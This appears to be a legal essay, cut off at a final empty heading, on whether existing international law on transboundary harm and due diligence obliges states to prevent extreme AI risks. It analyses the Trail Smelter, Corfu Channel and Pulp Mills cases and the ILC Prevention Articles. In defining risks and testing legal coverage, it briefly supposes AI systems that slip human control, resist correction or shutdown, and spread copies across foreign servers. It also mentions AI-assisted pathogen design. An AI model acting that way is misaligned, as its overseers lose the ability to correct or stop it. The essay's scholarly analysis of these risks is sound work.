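# Whether existing international law on transboundary harm, due diligence and ultra-hazardous activities covers extreme AI risks

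## The argument and the law it rests on

International law consists of the rules that states recognise as binding in their dealings with one another. Much of it is set out in treaties, which bind the states that join them. Some of it is unwritten and very general, including a duty to prevent activities on a state's own territory from doing serious damage in other countries. Governments and tribunals worked out that duty in disputes over smelter fumes, rivers and chemical spills. International lawyers disagree on whether the duty also obliges states to act against the gravest risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

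The disagreement matters in practice because no treaty in force deals specifically with extreme AI risks. If the general rules of international law cover these risks, the countries where companies build the most advanced AI systems already have obligations to other countries, without signing anything new. If the rules don't cover them, only a new agreement can create those obligations. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) argues that AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology do not fit neatly into existing regimes, so each country is "more or less free" to develop them, and proposes a new international regime. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI.

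### What counts as an extreme AI risk

Extreme AI risk is the risk that developing or using advanced AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems across countries, or a lasting loss of human control. It takes three main forms. The first is deliberate misuse, in which people use an AI system to do great harm, for example by building a biological weapon or crippling power and hospital networks. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The third is a large accident, which can happen without malicious use or loss of control. For example, software that runs part of an electricity grid might fail and bring down the grids of several countries.

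In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) distinguish malicious use from malfunction, which includes both unreliable behaviour and loss of control. They describe the worst case as "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", a phrase from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, and add that experts disagree about how likely or how near it is. Their two classes also include fake content and biased outputs, which are harmful but fall below the threshold of extreme risk unless they lead to something far worse.

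The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a binding framework convention on AI in May 2024, and the European Union's AI Act, also binding, entered into force that August. The convention aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Act places duties on providers according to the level of risk. Druzin and colleagues observe that neither directly addresses the risk of extinction. This may slightly understate the Act's reach, since, as Scholefield and colleagues note, it classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as having "systemic risk". But the Act's duties on companies are not duties that states owe each other, and neither instrument settles what a host state owes the rest of the world if a system built on its territory causes a catastrophe abroad.

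### How a rule comes to bind a state

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, lists the sources of law the Court applies, mainly treaties, custom and general principles. The argument about AI relies heavily on custom because it binds states generally, while a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

Article 38 describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of lawyers that drafts statements of international law, identifies two elements in this phrase in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The first is what states do. The second is their acceptance that they do it because the law requires or permits it, which lawyers call opinio juris. For example, governments roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents,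 but this practice lacks opinio juris because no one thinks the law requires it.

The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a resolution with the ILC's conclusions in its annex, contains the working test. A lawyer must establish each element separately. Practice includes words as well as physical acts, along with legislation, court decisions and, in certain circumstances, inaction. It has to be widespread, representative and consistent, though no minimum period applies. Three details matter for AI:

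- The conduct of private actors does not count as practice, so safety pledges by AI companies cannot create custom, however many companies sign.
- A General Assembly resolution cannot by itself create a customary rule. It can only supply evidence of one or help one to develop.
- A state can keep itself outside a rule by objecting clearly and persistently, but it must begin while the rule is still forming. An objection that comes after the rule has settled is too late.

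General principles of law are harder to define. The standard examples are ideas that national legal systems share, such as good faith, and some lawyers add principles that developed within international law itself. Druzin and colleagues class the precautionary principle as a general principle. Under it, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Establishing a general principle does not require the same record of state practice as establishing custom, so the category attracts those who argue for a duty and is viewed with suspicion by their opponents.

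Much of the argument draws on the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles, which are not themselves law. The ILC recommended that states turn the draft into a convention, but they did not. Pemmaraju, the ILC's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly "took note" of the draft, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on it. The Prevention Articles therefore bind a state only to the extent that they restate customary law that already binds it. The ILC's mandate covers both the codification of existing law and its "progressive development", so a reader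 has to ask which of the two each article is. The basic duty of prevention has a long history, but a detail such as the requirement to wait up to six months for a neighbour's reply before authorising a hazardous project looks much more like a proposal.

Advisory opinions have a similar in-between status. The ICJ gives them in answer to a legal question from an authorised body, and they bind no state. Under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed in 2018, decisions of international courts, and of the ICJ in particular, are a "subsidiary means" for determining what custom contains, and lawyers commonly treat advisory opinions the same way. The Court's affirmation does not create a rule, but it makes the rule hard to deny. The duty to prevent transboundary harm, also known as the no-harm rule, owes part of its standing to such an affirmation. The International Law Commission cites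 the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons as confirmation that this duty is now part of the "corpus of international law".

### What a state answers for

The ILC finished a separate set of articles on state responsibility in 2001, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006). Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it. Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* describes the articles as "secondary" rules, which govern when a breach occurs and what follows from it but leave the content of the duties to other, "primary" rules. A duty to control AI therefore has to come from a primary rule.

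Under the rules of attribution, a state is responsible for the conduct of its legislative, executive and judicial organs, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Other private conduct is not attributed to the state.

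But the state is still responsible for its own organs' failure to act. Roberto Ago, an earlier special rapporteur, included both parts of the rule in one draft article, which appears in a United Nations record of the ILC's debates. Under its first paragraph, the act of a private individual is not an act of the state. The second leaves room for attributing to the state an omission by organs that ought to have prevented or punished the act. In the classic case, a crowd storms an embassy, and the host state is responsible if its police stood by, but not for the crowd's own acts.

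Suppose that a private company in state A trains a powerful AI model and sells access to it. A group abroad uses the model to develop a virus, and the virus kills large numbers of people in states B and C. If B tries to hold A responsible by arguing that the company's conduct was A's conduct, it will probably lose. The company is not an organ of A, it exercises no governmental authority, and nobody in A's government told it to release the model. Taxing the company, regulating it or even buying its products does not put its decisions under A's direction or control.

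B has a far stronger case if it relies on the conduct of A's parliament, ministries and regulators. These are indisputably organs of A, so their conduct is easy to attribute to it. B would argue that they knew or should have known of the danger and let the company go ahead without adequate checks. The argument about extreme AI risk takes this form because private companies do so much of the work at the frontier of AI. It would be different for a military laboratory, or for a company that built a system on government orders, because the state might then be responsible for the development itself.

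The drawback of this route is that B must show what A ought to have done, because A answers for its own neglect and not for the deaths as if it had released the virus. There is at least one loose precedent. In 1986 chemicals from a Sandoz warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine, and according to the International Law Commission the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. The claim against A has the same structure, since Sandoz was a private firm and Switzerland answered for its own regulation. The evidence is thin, however, because the Commission relies on newspaper reports from November 1986 and a journal article, and no court ruled on the point.

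The Prevention Articles place the duty to prevent harm on the "state of origin", the state on whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. Territory takes priority, and the International Law Commission treats it as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. An AI company may have its headquarters in one country and its data centres in another. Where several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply with the Articles, individually and, where appropriate, together.

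### Effort and outcome

Some obligations require a state to bring about a result. If a state has promised to return a seized ship by the first of May and misses that date, it is in breach, however hard its officials tried. Other obligations concern conduct. A state that must do what it reasonably can to find a missing foreigner has complied if it searched properly, even if it found nobody.

The no-harm rule is an obligation of conduct. Article 3 of the Prevention Articles requires the state of origin to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at any event to minimise the risk of it. The International Law Commission explains this as a duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable and appropriate efforts but not a guarantee that no harm will occur. A catastrophe therefore does not prove a breach, because an AI system built on a state's territory could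 kill people abroad even if the state had done everything due diligence requires.

Whether a state can be in breach before any harm occurs matters a great deal for extreme risks, since some of the events in question might leave few governments to bring a claim. Under Article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation, the breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs", which suggests that other states would have to wait for the disaster before they could allege a breach of the duty to prevent it. The reply is that due diligence also includes steps that states must take before any harm occurs. The Prevention Articles call for prior authorisation of hazardous activities, an assessment of the risk before authorisation, and notice to the states that the activity might affect. If these steps are themselves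 binding custom, a government that licenses a dangerous project without any assessment is in breach on the day it signs the licence, whether or not harm follows.

### The premises

With these distinctions in place, the main argument has six premises.

1. States have a general duty to prevent serious harm from crossing their borders. It belongs to custom, so it binds states that never signed a treaty on the subject.
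2. The duty reaches the kinds of harm that AI could do. The Prevention Articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, but they cover only activities that threaten such harm through their "physical consequences", and software is an awkward fit for those words.
3. The duty applies to new technologies without fresh consent. A state that is bound by the general rule does not have to accept it again for each invention.
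4. Extreme AI risk is well enough established to trigger the duty. The Prevention Articles extend to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which helps, yet experts disagree about whether the probability here is low, substantial or negligible.
5. Due diligence then demands definite measures in advance, such as licensing, testing and warnings to other states. General concern about AI is not enough.
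6. Many states, or at any rate the main host states, have not taken those measures. Scholefield and colleagues, writing in early 2025, reported a common complaint among researchers that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

The conclusion is that those states are already in breach of international law, before any catastrophe. A critic who rejects any of the first four premises denies that the duty covers extreme AI risk at all. If the fifth premise is false, a duty remains but nobody can tell what would satisfy it. If only the sixth is false, the law does apply to AI and the states concerned have complied with it. The sixth is also the one premise that a government can make false by legislating.

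Two further lines of argument support the main one and avoid some of its weak points. The first starts from ultra-hazardous activities, which are lawful but can cause exceptionally grave damage even when carried out with care. The International Law Commission says their danger is "rarely expected to materialize" but may be grave if it does, and it treats them as covered by the Prevention Articles. If advanced AI belongs in this class, a state that hosts it may have to take more care than usual. Some lawyers argue for strict liability, a duty to compensate for damage without proof of fault. Strict liability would make the fifth and sixth premises unnecessary, because it would no longer matter whether the state had been careful. But it would apply mainly after the damage, when compensation could do little for people who had been killed.

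The other line of argument starts from the right to life in human rights law. A state must not kill people unlawfully, and it must also protect their lives against certain threats. Druzin and colleagues combine this positive obligation with the precautionary principle and conclude that states must regulate AI even while the size of the threat is uncertain. A state owes this duty to its own population, so the duty applies even when an AI system endangers nobody abroad. It is harder to apply to foreigners abroad, because human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. Most of the people a global catastrophe would kill live outside the jurisdiction of the state where it began.

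## Which harms the duty to prevent transboundary harm covers

Few governments would deny that they have some duty to stop serious harm from crossing their borders. It is much less certain that this duty covers the kinds of harm AI could do, because nearly all the authority for it comes from disputes over fumes, mines and rivers. Coverage depends largely on whether a claimant relies on the version of the duty that protects the environment or the one that protects the rights of states in general.

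### The cases behind the duty

The oldest of these cases concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged trees, soil and crops in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to put the dispute to a tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal found that the fumes had done damage between 1932 and 1937 and ordered an indemnity of $78,000, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Lawyers still cite the tribunal's second award, of 1941, which held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada therefore had to make sure that the smelter reduced its pollution.

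The Trail Smelter award was the first decision to hold a state liable for damage in another country without a treaty creating the duty, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Trail Smelter Arbitration*. The precedent is narrower than its fame suggests. Canada had consented to the arbitration, and the terms of reference, reproduced in *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, required the tribunal to apply United States law and practice on similar questions as well as international law. The arbitrators also had no reason to consider any harm other than that done by fumes to land and the people living on it.

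The Corfu Channel case concerned naval mines, not pollution. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) records that the British navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and believed it safe. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut twenty-two moored mines there. Nobody established who had laid them, and Albania argued that nobody had proved it knew about them.

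The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) records that the Court still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five. The judges inferred from indirect evidence that Albania must have known of the minefield, and Albania had warned no one. The journal note *Corfu Channel Case* reports that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented from this part of the judgment. According to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the majority relied on basic humanity, the freedom of shipping, and each state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, summarises the judgment as also finding that the Royal Navy violated Albania's sovereignty when it swept the strait for mines that November. A threatened state therefore may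 not simply enter another state's territory to clear the danger itself.

Environmental diplomacy later gave the duty a more specific form. Under Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which the International Law Commission quotes in its commentary, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. They also have a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats the rule. Neither declaration is binding, but the ICJ accepted the obligation as existing law in paragraph 29 of its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court referred to the corpus of international law relating to the environment, so its statement was narrower than the Commission's use of it suggests. However, in the same paragraph the Court described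 the environment as the living space and the very health of human beings, including those not yet born. That description would be the starting point for an argument that the environmental rule covers a pandemic.

In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the ICJ traced the customary rule of prevention to the due diligence that every state owes in its own territory, citing the 1949 Corfu Channel passage. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills and a port terminal on a river it shares with Argentina without first going through the joint commission that the two countries had set up by treaty. As Pemmaraju relates, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones, and considered a declaration a sufficient remedy. Argentina had a right to information and negotiation but no veto.

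In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, one about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River and the other about a road Costa Rica had built beside it. Neither country proved that the other had caused it significant harm, but Costa Rica was still in breach because it had started the road without an environmental impact assessment. Nicaragua's dredging posed no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment or to notify or consult Costa Rica. The judgment is relevant to catastrophic risks because it shows that a state can break the law on prevention before any harm occurs. However, the procedural duties begin only once a risk of significant harm exists.

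### An environmental rule and a general one

These authorities support two different rules. The environmental rule is better established, because treaties, declarations and several ICJ decisions support it. A state can break it without knowing of a particular danger. But the rule protects the environment, and a court would have to stretch the meaning of "environment" to cover a hospital's computers.

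The Corfu Channel rule protects any right of another state and is not tied to pollution. It covers the acts of private persons, even unidentified ones. Unlike the environmental rule, it requires that the state knew how people were using its territory and that this use was contrary to a right of the injured state. A state has no general right to be free of bad consequences from abroad.

Later lawyers have treated the 1949 judgment's general statement about territory as law, though a sceptic may object that the judgment is a thin basis for so broad a rule. Albania had left a known minefield in an international strait, and its failure to warn approaching ships would have decided the case without that statement. Pemmaraju describes the duty to stop private persons from using a state's territory to violate the rights of other states as "age-old and well-established" in custom. He also quotes Robert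 Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur on the subject, who acknowledged in 1983 that some people saw no rule in the diversity of state practice. Quentin-Baxter himself saw one constant, which he stated for danger in general rather than for pollution: a state in whose territory a danger arises "owes other States a duty to contain that danger".

Julio Barbosa, Quentin-Baxter's successor, tried in 1989 to write the knowledge condition into the draft articles, so that a state would be answerable only if it knew or had means of knowing that a risky activity was under way. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise. Developing countries objected because they had no means to judge the risks of plants that foreign companies were running on their territory. The final text contains neither version and relies on an objective idea of risk. This makes the Prevention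 Articles attractive to a claimant who cannot prove what a government knew about an AI model.

### What the Prevention Articles cover

Article 1 limits the draft to activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. The Commission included the first condition to keep the subject separate from ordinary state responsibility. The condition also lets a threatened state demand precautions without having to show that the activity is unlawful. International law does not forbid companies to train large AI models, so training them meets this condition.

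The Commission also considered attaching a list of covered activities but decided against it, because new technology would soon make any list out of date. It also reasoned that, except for certain ultra-hazardous activities, the risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how it is operated. AI is therefore covered if it meets the general conditions.

Under Article 2(b), harm means harm to persons, property or the environment. Here the Articles are plainly wider than Principle 21, and deaths count in their own right. "Significant" harm is more than detectable harm, but it does not have to be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry, property or agriculture in another state, and people must be able to measure that effect by factual and objective standards. The Commission accepted that views of what is significant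 change with time and with scientific knowledge. For extreme AI risks the threshold hardly matters, because any event that meets the definition of such a risk will pass it. (The probability that Article 2(a) requires is a separate matter.)

Article 2(c) requires harm in a place under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the state of origin. The two states do not need to share a border. Such places include ships and platforms, so an accident that disables another country's drilling platform on the high seas causes transboundary harm. The condition excludes activities that can harm only the country where they take place.

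The words "physical consequences" cause the main difficulty. The Commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from states' policies in "monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". If a central bank raises interest rates and people in a neighbouring country lose their jobs as a result, the Articles do not apply. For these reasons, the Commission required that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality.

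Its example is a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in war, so the Articles do not cover that danger. They do cover the danger of an accidental explosion, because it comes from the properties of the stored material. The example was not written with software in mind, but extreme AI risks also include both misuse and accidents.

### Why the Articles are still drafts

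The Articles are not a binding treaty, so a claimant has to know which of them are already customary law. According to Pemmaraju, courts have confirmed the duty of due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to cooperate with states at risk, and the principles have since become customary law. He has a stake in the answer, as the special rapporteur who steered the text to completion, and the judgments he relies on concern rivers and the seabed. Still, the core duties seem secure, since *Trail Smelter*, the 1996 opinion and *Pulp Mills* all support the basic duty in Article 3, and the 2015 judgment supports the duty to assess. These authorities give no comparable support to the more detailed provisions, such as Article 10's list of factors for balancing the interests of the states concerned or the compulsory fact-finding commission in Article 19.

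Governments disagreed widely about the Articles' legal status when the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee debated them in October 2022 (UN General Assembly, *Summary record of the 18th meeting*, 2023). Egypt called the duty to take all appropriate measures an established customary rule. A group of small island states thought parts of the Articles reflected custom. Iran accepted that states have a general duty of due diligence but regarded most of the rest as proposals for new law. The United States delegate, David Bigge, wanted states to treat the Articles as "non-binding standards". His view matters particularly here because so many of the leading AI companies are American. He did not dispute the older duty on which the Articles are based, and the United States would find it hard to do so, having won *Trail Smelter*.

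Mexico, Egypt, El Salvador, Portugal and Sierra Leone all supported a binding text, as the Commission had recommended. Others preferred to leave the draft as it was. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a treaty when courts and governments were already using the Articles as authoritative guidance. Türkiye's delegate wanted the flexibility of a non-binding text, according to the United Nations press account *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*. Sierra Leone's delegate warned that the committee was earning a reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's products. He said states often fear that negotiation will undo the compromises the Commission has reached, so they wait for the text to mature and leave the work to courts.

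The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the resolution that followed in December, commends the Articles to governments "once again" but makes no decision on a convention. The Assembly will return to the subject at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The long delay is weak evidence against the duty, since a state may oppose a treaty because it thinks the law is already clear or because it does not want to be bound. But the delay has meant that no government has had to vote on what "physical consequences" means.

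### Software and the physical test

The Articles would clearly apply if a data centre's cooling system poisoned a river shared by two countries. The extreme risks of AI, however, come from what a model can work out and what people or machines then do with the result. On a strict reading of the commentary, the Articles do not cover training a dangerous model, even if the model later contributes to millions of deaths, because the harm does not flow from any physical quality of the activity.

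This reading works badly where the software operates equipment. If an AI system controls the valves of a chemical plant near a border and a fault in the system releases a toxic cloud, the activity is running the plant, which clearly has a physical quality. It would be strange to exclude the leak from the Articles because a program opened the valve instead of an engineer. The same goes for AI systems that control power lines, dams, vehicles or laboratory robots. As long as the activity at issue includes the machines, the physical link remains even if the harm results from a chain of machine actions.

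Harm is harder to bring within the Articles when the causal chain passes through human decisions. Supporters of a wide reading can cite the Commission's general commentary, which mentions improved ability to trace "several intermediate links" between a hazardous activity and its effects, so an indirect route does not in itself exclude a harm. But that passage concerns physical links, and the stockpile example suggests that harm falls outside the Articles when it results from someone's later choice to use a dangerous thing. Foreseeability does not change this, because the use of weapons in war is foreseeable too. The supporters' best answer is that the Commission was thinking of "belligerent use", a decision to fight, which other rules of international law already govern. On this view, the example has little bearing on a private criminal who misuses a commercial product. The argument is respectable,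 but no court has adopted it.

Applying the word "physical" to the harm instead of the activity would also avoid the problem. Micronesia's delegate did this in 2022 when he described a duty to prevent "physical harm" to another state's environment, people and property. Deaths and burnt-out transformers would then qualify, whatever caused them. But Article 1 is worded differently, and the Commission's explanation of it differs from both. In the same debate, Egypt asked for a clarification of "physical consequences", so at least one government found the phrase unclear two decades after the Commission wrote it.

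A claimant who fails this test may still have a claim under custom, because Article 18 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (text provided by the Centre for International Law, 2001) preserves any obligations states have under other customary rules. The Commission adopted the physical condition to limit its own project and did not claim that custom has the same limit. Outside the Articles, however, the claimant has to prove from practice and judicial decisions that the customary duty extends to this sort of harm. Pemmaraju thinks that due diligence, authorisation and cooperation "could progressively be extended" beyond hazardous activities, and he mentions cyber attacks as a candidate, but he is predicting where the law may go rather than describing current law.

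### Four AI harms

Harm from an engineered pathogen is the easiest extreme harm to classify, though it is among the hardest to trace to a state. Illness and death are harm to persons, and a virus physically crosses borders, as sulphur dioxide does. If a laboratory in state A designs a virus with the help of an AI system and the virus escapes, the Articles cover the laboratory, and A is in much the same position as a state that hosts an explosives store. In 2022 Cameroon asked that the work on transboundary harm take biological harm into account, but the existing definition does not exclude it.

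The physical link becomes doubtful if A hosts only the company that runs the model, and a group abroad uses the model to make the virus and releases it on purpose. The deaths then also depend on the group's decision. The victims' best route against A is the Corfu Channel rule, but it is doubtful that A knew enough for the rule to apply. Albania knew of a particular minefield, and a government that knows only that AI models can sometimes help biologists knows much less than that. The case would be closer to Albania's if A's regulator had test results showing that this model gave working instructions to anyone who asked, and A neither acted nor warned anybody. The victims would have an easier claim against the country where the group had its laboratory, since the dangerous physical work took place there.

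The Corfu Channel rule is the natural one to apply first to a cyber attack that shuts down hospitals or cuts off power, because people are using computers or AI systems in one country against another. The victim state does not need to identify the attackers, just as Britain never had to show who laid the mines, but it must show that the host state knew of the attack. It must also name the right that the attack violated, which is harder than in the 1949 case, where the ships were exercising a right of passage. The victim would probably invoke its sovereignty, and lawyers dispute how sovereignty applies to computer networks. Whether the Articles cover the attack depends largely on its effects. Burnt-out generators or the deaths of patients on ventilators would count as harm to property and persons, though it is doubtful whether the activity behind them had a physical quality. An attack that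 only locks a hospital's billing records causes no obvious physical harm.

Most financial collapses would fall outside both rules. If AI trading systems in one country set off a crash that ruined banks in thirty others, the Commission's exclusion would not apply, because it covers state policies and a trading program is not a policy. But the losses would have no physical cause, and the environment would be unharmed. The Corfu Channel rule would not help either, because states have no general right to be spared economic loss. Even in the smelter dispute, where fumes were a physical cause, a 1931 report reprinted by the United Nations refused any indemnity for traders' lost business, professionals' lost clientele or a county's lost taxes. Akiko Takano, whose work on cybersecurity Pemmaraju discusses, does count financial loss among the non-physical effects that transboundary harm may have,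 but the older cases do not support her view. The answer might be different if an AI system broke into foreign banks and erased their records, since that looks like an attack on property and belongs with the cyber cases. Deaths from hunger or untreated illness after a crash would be harm to persons, but a court might well find them too remote from the trading.

Harm from loss of control would count as transboundary even though a system that nobody can stop would also harm its country of origin. The Commission excluded only harm that stays entirely within the state of origin, so every other country is a "State likely to be affected". The physical test is also easier to meet here than with misuse, because no outsider has to decide to do harm. If the system acts through power grids, factories or weapons, and if its tendency to act against its makers' intentions is a property of the system itself,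 the danger is more like the stockpile exploding by accident than the stockpile being used in war. A strict lawyer would still reply that this tendency is not a physical property.

People might lose control of AI systems gradually, with no deaths or destruction, as the systems took over decisions that nobody could later take back. That would be a disaster on almost any view, but it is hard to express as measurable harm to persons, property or the environment, which is all the Articles cover. The Corfu Channel rule could in principle apply, since a state's right to govern itself is surely among the rights of states. But the rule concerns territory that someone uses for wrongful acts, and it is unclear whose acts these would be if the system has no legal personality and its makers intended none of it. A claimant would have to argue that the company's decision to keep running the system was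 the wrongful use, and that the host state knew what was happening. Once copies of the system run on servers in many countries, each of those countries also becomes a state of origin with its own duties, and a claim against the first host begins to look like a dispute among states that all failed in the same way.

### Harm beyond any state's territory

The Articles do not cover the open ocean or other places that belong to no state. Barbosa considered including them in 1996. According to Pemmaraju, the conclusion at the time was that the project could not readily cover damage to such areas unless the damage also had measurable physical effects on people, property or resources under some state's control. The environmental rule is broader here, because Principle 21 and the 1996 opinion both protect areas beyond national jurisdiction.

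Under the Institute of International Law's resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and they owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The resolution has no "physical consequences" requirement and covers any activity under a state's jurisdiction or control that may entail a risk of harm, including a low probability of disastrous impacts, so AI development could qualify without the argument about stockpiles. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers whose resolutions do not bind states, and this one's preamble refers to the "progressive development" of the rules as well as their clarification, so part of the text is a proposal rather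 than existing law.

The resolution has a narrow use for extreme AI risk. It would apply if an AI-designed organism spread through the plankton of the high seas, even before any country could show damage of its own. It defines the environment by natural elements such as water, air, soil, animals and plants, and its list of areas omits outer space. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live on the territory of some state, so claims for their deaths would still fall under the rules on harm to states.

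## Whether old rules apply to a technology nobody foresaw

A government that hosts AI companies could concede that a virus designed with AI would cause the kind of harm the law covers, and still deny that it has a duty to prevent that harm. It would argue that customary law binds states because they accept it as law, and that no state has accepted a duty of prevention for AI. If that is right, the main argument fails at its third premise, that a general rule covers new technologies without fresh consent.

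### The objection from consent

Sceptics can cite the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that a court may not presume restrictions on the independence of states. A country that wants to limit what another country allows at home therefore has to prove that international law requires the limit.

Proof of custom exists for fumes and rivers. But lawyers tend to restate the rule more and more broadly, so that a rule about smelter fumes becomes one about pollution, then about hazardous activities, and finally about anything dangerous on a state's territory. Governments never considered most of what the broadest version would require. If they had, they might have insisted on exceptions, a cap on costs or a closed list of activities. On this view, anyone who reads custom broadly is making law for states without their consent.

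The objection combines three claims that need separate answers. The first is that the people who made these rules did not have AI in mind. The second is that states have neither practice nor opinio juris on preventing harm from AI. The third is that governments would not be discussing new rules and institutions for AI if they thought existing law already dealt with it.

### Rules older than the technology

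Existing international law was written before anyone foresaw AI, but that proves little about whether it applies. Nuclear weapons were also newer than most of the law of war when the ICJ considered them in its 1996 advisory opinion. The court held that humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". It also held that the UN Charter's limits on the use of force apply whatever weapon a state uses. *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, a 2024 Just Security essay, relies on these holdings to argue that international law is technology-neutral and already applies to AI. A few rules concern a single technology, such as radio broadcasting, but the essay treats most as general enough to cover new technologies through "evolutionary interpretation".

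The nuclear precedent is modest. The United States, Britain and Russia had all told the Court that the law of armed conflict governed nuclear weapons, so the judges did not have to impose an old rule on states that rejected it. The general rules also did not settle the main question, because the Court could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

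The opinion is still useful because it shows what makes a rule neutral. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. The duty to prevent transboundary harm likewise applies whatever the source of the danger. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration covers "activities" without naming any, and the Prevention Articles don't list any either. But the environmental rule does limit what it protects. A government can't escape the rule by arguing that nobody was thinking of AI in 1972, but technology neutrality doesn't extend the rule to harms such as bank failures.

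A more careful version of the historical claim rests on AI's autonomy. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, compares technological risk with ecological risk because both cross borders, accumulate and may be irreversible. AI can also act autonomously, and he argues that such technologies change the conditions under which lawyers can attribute responsibility at all. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, observes that regulators have generally treated AI as a tool and left responsibility with humans, an approach that works only while AI stays within the limits people set.

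An AI system's autonomy would be a serious problem for a rule that depended on whose act caused the harm, but it is less serious for a duty of prevention, which binds the state and concerns what its officials and companies do before the system runs. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada had to control the smelter even though nobody had directed its fumes towards Washington State.

### From treaty words to custom

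Supporters of a wide reading also point to how courts interpret old treaties. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the Spanish word *comercio* meant trade in goods, which would have excluded boats carrying tourists. The ICJ disagreed in its 2009 *Navigational Rights* judgment. It presumed that states intend a generic term's meaning to evolve when they put it into a treaty of unlimited duration. The Court therefore gave "commerce" its present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for payment.

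This reasoning depends on consent, because the two governments chose an open word and had to expect its meaning to change. It does not transfer directly to custom, which has no agreed text. Judges wrote the well-known sentence in *Corfu Channel* about the use of territory, so nobody can presume that states chose generic words. The sentence only summarizes the law, and a court would be wrong to interpret it as if it were a treaty clause.

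A narrower argument remains. Custom consists of what states have accepted, so the argument depends on how general a rule they accepted. If they accepted responsibility only for fumes, a duty concerning viruses would be a new rule, and its supporters would need new practice to prove it. The duty would be the old rule applied to new facts if states accepted a duty to control dangerous activities of every kind. The Stockholm and Rio declarations favour the second reading, since governments chose those words, though in texts that do not bind them. The International Law Commission's commentary on identifying custom allows cautious deduction of this kind from a more general rule, as long as that rule itself reflects a practice that states accept as law.

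Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which observed that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. They conclude that the principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life that originates in a state, including AI development. The conclusion may be correct, but the court was discussing environmental damage, and a sceptic would dispute extending the principle from there to every threat to life.

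### What governments have said about AI

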